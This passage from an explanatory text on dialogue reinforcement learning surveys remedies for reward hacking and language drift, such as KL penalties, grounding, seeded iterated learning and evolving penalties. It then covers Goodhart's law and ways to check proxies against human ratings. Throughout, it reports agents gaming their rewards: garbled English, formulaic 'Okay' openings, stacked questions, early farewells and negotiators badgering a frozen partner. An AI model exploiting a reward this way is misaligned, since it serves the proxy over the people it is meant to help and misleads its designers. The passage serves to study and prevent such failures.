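In the 2020 follow-up, Jaques and colleagues again found higher totals with the penalty (11.30 and 12.18) than without it (8.70 to 10.17). All of these totals were below the untuned model's, so the penalty prevented only part of the damage.

The penalised agents presumably incurred little penalty for becoming uniformly cheerful, because cheerful sentences are plausible English. The penalty limits how far a policy moves in the direction set by the reward.

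*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that an explicit KL penalty yielded more proxy reward, but no more true reward, at a given distance from the starting model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage a proxy can do without correcting the proxy. The paper also notes that some recent large training runs omitted the penalty, including one that used fixed rules to reward reasoning.

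The penalty is still typical for rewards based on human preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the program applies the penalty to each word and adds the reward at the end of the reply.

Gradient regularisation may restrain the policy better than a KL penalty. It discourages solutions where a small change in the parameters would sharply change the objective. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the KL penalty worked reasonably well, but gradient regularisation usually did better, especially when the reward model was weak. A language model judged the results, so they don't show what people would prefer.

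Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that any cap on a model's distance from human language also caps its expected reward, at least for tasks with checkable answers. This is because the highest reward requires putting all the probability on the best answer, which human text never does. The theorem doesn't establish how much reward is lost under a particular cap. It also doesn't prove that the text must become unreadable to earn more reward, since growing more certain of an ordinary answer already counts as drift under their definition. When the reward is a flawed proxy, some of the lost reward would have come from exploitation that the designer wanted to prevent.

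### Keeping grammar and meaning

Other remedies target language drift between agents that learn a task together. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) describes a game for measuring this drift and testing remedies. One agent translates a French picture caption into English, and a second agent translates that English into German. The first agent's reward is the log-probability that the second assigns to the correct German caption. The reward doesn't directly score the English, but the researchers can compare it with a human-written English caption.

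To keep the English readable, they added two terms to the reward:

R = log p(German | English) + β₁ log p(English) + β₂ log p(picture | English)

The second term comes from a language model and is high for plausible English. The third comes from a model that matches captions to pictures, and it is high when the message fits the picture that the French caption describes. Tying words to something outside the text is called grounding. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with the human captions, when the language model is trained on Wikipedia articles.

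| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| First agent frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| German reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With the language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With both | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With only the German reward, the agents got better at the task, but their English became incoherent. One message about an old man in a black jacket began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated the last word, yet the second agent still produced the German for "man". Freezing the first agent preserved the English but reduced the improvement in German.

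The language-model term restored most of the English but did not preserve meaning on its own. Agents trained with this term and no grounding wrote slightly more probable English than agents trained with both, but their messages were further from the human captions. The message about the old man, for example, no longer described the jacket as black. These agents also scattered their messages with quotation marks, which are common in the text that language models learn from but rare in captions. This was an easy way to look like ordinary English, so the language-model term was itself a proxy that training could exploit.

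Some words also changed meaning. One model wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human version had "child", although nothing in its training data connected the two words. Lee and colleagues saw such swaps mainly in agents with neither added term, less often in agents with the language-model term, and never in agents with both.

Grounding requires a picture or some other record of what each message should mean, which is available for image captions but not for a conversation about a bad week at work. Grounding would also miss the pragmatic drift that Lazaridou and colleagues found, in which two agents gave a private meaning to fluent, true sentences.

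### Mixing in human text and starting again from a teacher

A method that needs no pictures is to keep training the agent on human text while it learns the task. Lewis and colleagues did this with their negotiators. In general, the agent minimises

L = L_task + α · L_human

where L_human is the ordinary imitation loss and α is its weight. There is a theoretical reason to expect this to help. Sullivan and Koller prove that imitation training can move a model only a limited distance from human language, because it pulls the model towards a fixed body of text. Reinforcement learning on final answers has no such limit. Their proof covers each kind of training alone, however, so it offers no guarantee for a mixture.

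Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tested the mixture in the translation game and proposed an alternative. Theirs came from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A learner who hears only a limited number of examples picks up regular patterns more easily than oddities, so the oddities tend to disappear. The procedure repeats four steps:

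1. Copy the current pair of agents, the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a limited time, 4,000 steps in the translation game.
3. Have the first teacher write English messages for the training captions, and train the first student to imitate them for only 200 steps.
4. Freeze the first student and train the second student on its messages for 300 steps.

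The next round then starts from these students. They keep what they have learned about the task, but they learn their English by brief imitation and never directly from the reward.

In the results below, "improbability" is the negative log-probability of the messages under a language model, so lower numbers mean more ordinary English. The last column shows how often a program, given the English message, could pick the right picture out of 20.

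| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Improbability | Right picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Task only, message length capped | 26.94 | 23.41 | 5.04 | 18.9% |
| Human text mixed in, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Human text mixed in, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Human text mixed in, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
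| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

Giving human text more weight in training reduces drift in the English but limits improvement in the German. Seeded iterated learning got the best German score and kept the English about where it started. The length cap raised English BLEU by nearly nine points while the messages stayed almost as improbable as before, so BLEU alone can be misleading.

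Lu and colleagues checked that imitation was what limited drift. In most rounds, the student's English was more probable than its teacher's after the imitation step. When they stopped the procedure partway and continued with ordinary task training, the English deteriorated sharply, so the method limits drift only while it is running.

They also tried a KL penalty against a frozen language model trained on captions, and both the English and the German came out worse than with no remedy. They blame the part of the penalty that encourages varied output. This result comes from one game with small networks, but it shows that a penalty that works in chat may not work in other settings.

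The human evidence is more limited. Twenty-two people compared pairs of English translations, sometimes with the French original in view. When they could see the original, they preferred seeded iterated learning to task-only training 88 percent of the time and to the mixture with human text 63 percent of the time, though the second difference could be chance. The agent still made mistakes with rare words. For a man climbing a rock wall, it wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad."

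Each figure in the table comes from the point in training where the German was best, so the table doesn't show a problem that the mixture develops later. When Lu, Singhal and colleagues trained for longer in a second paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), the mixture's English suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. At the same point, the task and the human text began to pull the parameters in opposite directions. A higher α only delayed the collapse. The researchers suspect a mismatch in the data, because the human text came from recorded talks and the task used picture captions.

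Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but its agents gave lower probabilities to real human translations. Adding human text to the teachers' training, while the students only imitated them, also avoided collapse and gave the highest English BLEU score of all the methods.

These remedies all limit language drift, which is enough in a game where the task score reliably measures success. A reward for good conversation is a less reliable measure, and an agent can exploit it while still writing fluent English. Seeded iterated learning might even reinforce such an exploit, because a teacher that opens every reply in the same way gives its student a very regular pattern to imitate.

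### Penalties written during training

A method called Dynalize looks for fluent bad habits while they are spreading. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used it to train a 35-billion-parameter model to write a counsellor's replies to patients. The main reward came from a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. Dynalize adds three parts:

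- The *proposer* is a large language model that reads 32 recent replies every five training steps, along with their scores. It looks for faults in the replies that scored above average for their prompt and describes at most one new fault each time. A fault counts only if it appears in replies to at least two different prompts.
- The *buffer* is the list of penalties in force. A new penalty enters unless it duplicates an existing one, and a penalty leaves when none of the sampled replies triggers it.
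- The *judge* is a smaller language model that checks every reply against the whole list.

The reward at training step t is

rₜ(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ Σⱼ hⱼ(x, y)

where x is the conversation so far, y is the reply and r_RM is the reward model's score. The sum runs over the penalties in the buffer, hⱼ is 1 if the judge finds fault j and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. Suppose a reply scores 1.5 but opens with filler and asks three questions at once. If both habits are on the list, its reward falls to 0.5, and a plainer reply that scores 0.8 beats it.

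In a separate test of quality, the same language model played a patient and rated the conversation from 1 to 6. With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the test score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training. With Dynalize, the test score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. Averaged over the last part of training, the biggest difference was on a scale for natural, unformulaic language, where the score was 3.66 with Dynalize and 2.52 without.

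When the agent was trained without penalties, the share of its replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent. With Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty for such openings entered the buffer. The agent trained without penalties also stacked questions. When one patient mentioned having ice cream with their wife after her dental appointment, it asked what she had been like "on that first date" and then whether the patient would rather discuss family or something else. The agent trained with Dynalize asked one question, whether the place was special or the outing spontaneous.

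Both agents trained with a form of KL regularisation, but it did not stop "Okay" from spreading. Starting a single reply with "Okay" is normal, so the problem is its repetition across replies.

This suggests that longer practice conversations might solve the problem, since the reward model could then detect repetition. Baldo and colleagues tested this with a simulated patient. The agent wrote up to four replies per conversation, and the reward model scored each reply given the earlier ones. With the reward model alone, the agent still exploited the reward, and the test score rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. The proposer again found stacked questions and menus of options. With Dynalize, the test score stayed high.

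Correcting the reward model did not work either. The researchers turned the faults they had found into about 15,000 new comparisons, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the reward model. The agent exploited the new version too, mostly in different ways. For example, it had been long-winded before, but now it closed conversations with fragments such as "Night."

Dynalize can act only after a habit has appeared in the agent's replies. The judge is given one reply at a time, so it cannot penalise tiresome uses of "Okay" without also penalising harmless ones. The proposer may sometimes be wrong to overrule a reward model based on psychologists' choices. Several of the proposer's penalties are for restating what the patient has said, which counsellors do deliberately to show that they have understood.

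The evidence comes entirely from language models, and Baldo and colleagues report no ratings from clinicians or patients. The same model served as the proposer, played the patient and rated the conversations. When two other models re-rated the same conversations, the gaps were at least as large, which makes a biased judge a less likely explanation for the gaps.

### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on the failure. A counsellor agent that starts most replies with "Okay" still writes grammatically, unlike agents that produce "to me to me".

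| Remedy | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A frozen model of human text | Exploits in plausible English, such as constant cheerfulness |
| Mixing in human text | Human text that resembles the task | Drift at low weights, and late collapse |
| Language-model term | A model of ordinary English | Words that change their meaning |
| Grounding | A picture or other record of each message's meaning | Private conventions, and talk with nothing to picture |
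| Seeded iterated learning | Good starting language and repeated rounds of imitation | Bad habits regular enough to imitate |
| Penalties written during training | A capable proposer and a judge for every reply | Habits that have not yet appeared, or that the proposer does not recognise |

Designers can combine these methods, as Lu and colleagues did with human text and iterated learning. Each method has a strength to set, such as c, α or λ. The training reward is a poor guide to that setting because weaker restraint usually lets the reward rise further. Late in training, the counselling agent without penalties averaged 1.00 on the reward model, while the agent that held better conversations averaged 0.92.

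## Checking a reward against human judgement

A designer who can't trust the training reward needs other evidence that a higher score means a better conversation. The obvious test is to score several chatbots with the proxy, have people rate the same chatbots, and check whether the proxy scores rise with the human ratings. Researchers usually report the correlation, r, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear trend, but a proxy with r close to 1 can still be a bad reward.

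### Predicting ratings from self-play

Self-play can help to evaluate chatbots as well as to train them. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, had people chat with 12 bots for at least three turns and rate each bot's quality from 1 to 7. They then computed features of these chats, including sentiment, laughter, questions, the length of the person's messages and the similarity between the two sides' lines. They combined the features in the formula

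M = λ₀ + Σᵢ λᵢ mᵢ

where mᵢ is the value of feature i. The researchers used linear regression to find the weights λᵢ that best predicted the ratings.

Each bot was scored without human help by averaging M over 100 conversations it had with itself, each ten turns long. The weights behind a bot's score came only from people's chats with the other 11 bots. Across the 12 bots, the scores had a correlation above 0.7 with the quality ratings from live chats, while earlier automatic measures stayed below 0.5.

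With only twelve bots, though, an r of exactly 0.7 would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.9. The bots were also closely related, since six had learned from film scripts and six from Reddit. The Reddit bots had an average quality rating of 2.68, compared with 2.26 for the others. A measure that recorded only a bot's training text would have correlated at 0.83 with the ratings. Holding out one bot at a time doesn't rule out this shortcut, because five others with the same training text remain in the data. Computing the correlation within each group of six would be a stricter test.

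None of the bots had trained on M, either. Ghandeharioun and colleagues urge caution about using it as a reward, since in self-play the agent writes both sides of the conversation. They recommend scoring conversations with a different model or a frozen copy instead. Jaques and colleagues, an overlapping team, trained agents on many of the same features, one at a time. People rated none of these agents above the untuned model, though the small, fixed log may partly explain this.

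### When a valid proxy stops working

The reward model for heart reactions did even better on a similar test. Han and colleagues averaged its scores on the same 10,000 prompts for each of ten versions of Meta's chatbot, none tuned for hearts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. But a chatbot trained to raise the score still learned to say "bye" too often.

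The 0.95 figure measures how well the score predicts hearts, not how closely hearts follow the quality of a conversation. It also comes from ten chatbots that had no incentive to overuse farewells, so it is weak evidence about a chatbot that has one.

A proxy can look valid and then fail. As an invented example, suppose a bot asks an average of q questions per turn and quality is 2q − q².

| Questions per turn (q) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
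|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

Suppose a designer tests only four bots, which ask between 0.2 and 0.8 questions per turn (q). Quality rises from 0.36 to 0.96 across that range, and its correlation with q is 0.98. The straight line 0.2 + q passes within 0.04 of all four points, and human ratings are rarely precise enough to reveal the difference. At three questions per turn, the line predicts a quality of 3.2, but the true value is −3. A reward of one point per question would keep pushing the agent to ask more questions even after quality had peaked at q = 1.

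Real ratings can follow the same kind of curve. See and colleagues adjusted how rare their chatbot's words were, on a scale from 0 to 1, and people who chatted with each version rated how engaging it was from 1 to 4.

| Word rarity | 0.111 | 0.150 | 0.177 | 0.212 | 0.255 | 0.404 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | 2.41 | 2.76 | 2.82 | 2.96 | 2.91 | 2.39 |

The correlation between word rarity and engagingness is 0.96 across the first four versions but −0.23 across all six. The best version used words about as rare as those in people's own messages, while the last one often produced nonsense. A designer who had tested only the first four might have rewarded rare words and trained the agent to produce nonsense.

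The curve for questions is much flatter:

| Turns with a question | 2.0% | 17.3% | 48.9% | 65.7% | 79.7% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | 2.84 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.99 | 2.87 | 2.74 |

The highest and lowest ratings differ by 0.25, which is less than twice the likely error, so they suggest but do not establish that constant questions make a chatbot less engaging. Rewarding questions may also do little to improve engagement even when a chatbot asks fewer than the best-rated amount, since going from almost no questions to that amount raised the rating by only 0.15.

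Repetition had a larger effect. In the original chatbot, 46.9 percent of word pairs had already appeared in its earlier turns, and people rated it 2.29. Cutting that share to 0.75 percent raised the rating to 2.93, and blocking repeated pairs altogether had about the same effect (2.87). But the version with the rarest words repeated only 0.01 percent of its word pairs and was rated only 2.39, so a reward based only on avoiding repetition would give nonsense a nearly perfect score.

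### Goodhart's law and hackable rewards

The general principle is Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials try to use it to control events.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe several ways this can happen. One is luck, because the highest score among many bots is probably due in part to error, so the top bot is usually less good than it looks. Another, which they call extremal, occurs when optimisation moves into a region where the reward no longer tracks human judgement as it did before, as with the rarest words.

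A causal failure occurs when a feature accompanies quality without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may tend to be longer, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Similarly, farewells attract more hearts than other messages, but an early goodbye doesn't make people like the conversation.

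The harm from errors in a reward depends on how large they can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a proxy as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, selecting for high scores still works, though less well than the scores suggest. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, the correlation between the proxy and the true goal turns negative among the top scores. Conversation rewards may well have such extreme errors, because a garbled line can sometimes score far above any sensible reply.

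Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy can never mislead. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is a policy's expected return. In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. They proved that, over the set of all policies, a pair of rewards can avoid this in only two ways. Either both rewards rank every policy in the same order, or one of them gives every policy the same return and is therefore useless as a guide.

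Suppose an agent can pick a policy at random before each conversation and keep to it throughout. If the proxy and the true reward never disagree, one policy is best under both and another is worst under both. The agent can mix these two, for example by following the best policy in 60 percent of conversations and the worst in the rest. If the proxy rated some other policy as equal to a mix with 70 percent best, while the true reward rated it as equal to one with 50 percent, switching to that policy from the 60 percent mix would raise the proxy return and lower the true return. The two rewards would then disagree, so they must match every policy to the same mix, which means they rank all policies identically.

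The result is less strict for a finite set of policies, where some simplified proxies are safe. In one of the paper's examples, a robot cleans three equally valuable rooms, each either completely or not at all. A reward for cleaning two particular rooms is safe, but a reward for cleaning only the attic is not, because the robot would score higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both of the other rooms. But a dialogue policy gives a probability to each reply, and training can adjust those probabilities by any amount, so the stricter result applies.

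The theorem doesn't imply that training will find the harmful change, and Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trained agents on imperfect proxies in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees. In 19.3 percent of their experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. A fall was less likely when the proxy was closer to the true reward. The percentage depends on the environments they chose, so it isn't an estimate for dialogue.

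*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more practical definition of reward hacking. It requires a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as a model trained by imitation. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. In chat experiments, this means comparing the trained agent with the untuned model.

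They also proved how much a correlation can guarantee:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and r is the correlation for individual turns. The term χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. If an agent gives a single reply, and it is always the same one, which the base policy gave with probability p, then χ² is 1/p − 1.

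Suppose r is 0.95 and the agent always gives a reply that used to appear once in 100 times. The square root is then √(0.0975 × 99), or about 3.1, so the formula guarantees an improvement only if the proxy rises by more than 3.1 standard deviations. If r is 0.7, the proxy must rise by more than 7.1 standard deviations. A smaller rise might still be a real improvement, but the correlation can't guarantee it. The formula doesn't apply to the 0.95 correlation for hearts, because that correlation compares averages for whole chatbots instead of individual turns.

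### A checking procedure

Since a correlation measured before training can't show that a reward is safe, a designer has to look for particular failures as training proceeds.

Before training, the designer should choose some measures that aren't part of the reward. For a question reward, these could include the number of different questions and the share of turns that repeat an earlier one. They would catch the agent that raised its score by repeating one question. The measures must be separate from the reward, unlike the conversation length reported in 2016, which depended on nearly the same faults. Han and colleagues found that reply length changed by 2 percent or less, and they noticed the farewells only because they also read the replies and counted the word "bye".

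The next check pairs the agent with unfamiliar partners, such as simulated users built from models that had no part in its training. If it does much worse with them, it has probably learned to exploit its training partner's weaknesses. This would catch the negotiators that repeated their demands until a frozen model accepted them, as well as private codes between agents that learned together.

A program can search long self-play conversations for loops. If x₁, x₂, … are the lines of a conversation, a cycle of k lines appears as xₜ matching xₜ₋ₖ for at least k lines in a row. The program should include both speakers' lines and try every k up to half the length of the conversation. In the 2016 loop about names and ages, lines 5 to 7 repeat lines 2 to 4, so this search would find the loop at line 7, before either speaker had exactly repeated one of their own lines. Counting near matches would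 also find loops with small variations.

Comparing separate conversations can reveal an agent that uses the same lines every time. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared 100 self-play conversations from each bot. For one film-script bot, 19.5 percent of conversation pairs shared three consecutive lines, because it kept repeating phrases such as "what?" and "I'm sorry". People rated its quality at 2.18 and that of another film-script bot, which had no such overlap, at 2.13. They rated the first bot's diversity at 2.84 and the second's at 3.76, so a designer who had asked only about quality could have missed the problem.

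People should also rate the agent at several points during training, beginning with the untuned model. Plotting these ratings against the proxy would show when the two diverge, as they do in the invented example once the agent asks more than one question per turn. Testing only the final agent could show that training had gone wrong, but not when to stop. The ratings need to be fairly frequent because the true reward can collapse suddenly while the proxy keeps rising, as Skalse and colleagues note from earlier experiments. Each round also needs enough raters. See and colleagues had more than 100 per version and still could not be sure of a difference of 0.25.

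For these ratings, people should chat with the agent instead of reading transcripts. "I'm sorry" is a sensible reply to "you're weird", so a reader who saw only that exchange would have no reason to object. But in a live chat, the same film-script bot had already apologised twice in one turn and told a sad user that it didn't want to know. Readers in the same study who compared single replies also agreed with each other little more than chance would predict, scoring 0.18 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

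People who read a conversation can judge it differently from people who took part in it. When See and colleagues showed readers pairs of transcripts, 84 percent found a version with rarer words more interesting than the standard one. People who had chatted with the two versions rated them almost equally interesting, at 2.93 and 2.84, and thought the version with rarer words made slightly less sense. Comparing transcripts side by side may be a more sensitive test of interest, but it would not have revealed that the version made less sense unless readers were asked about it.

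Live chats would also expose a chatbot that says goodbye too early, because the person would still have something to say. The designer should ask for several ratings, since a chatbot can do well on one and badly on another. The most engaging version that See and colleagues tested scored 2.99 for engagingness, close to the 3.04 for human partners, but only 2.35 for seeming human, where human partners scored 3.35. Chat length can't replace these ratings, because people stayed longest with the agent that kept repeating its question.
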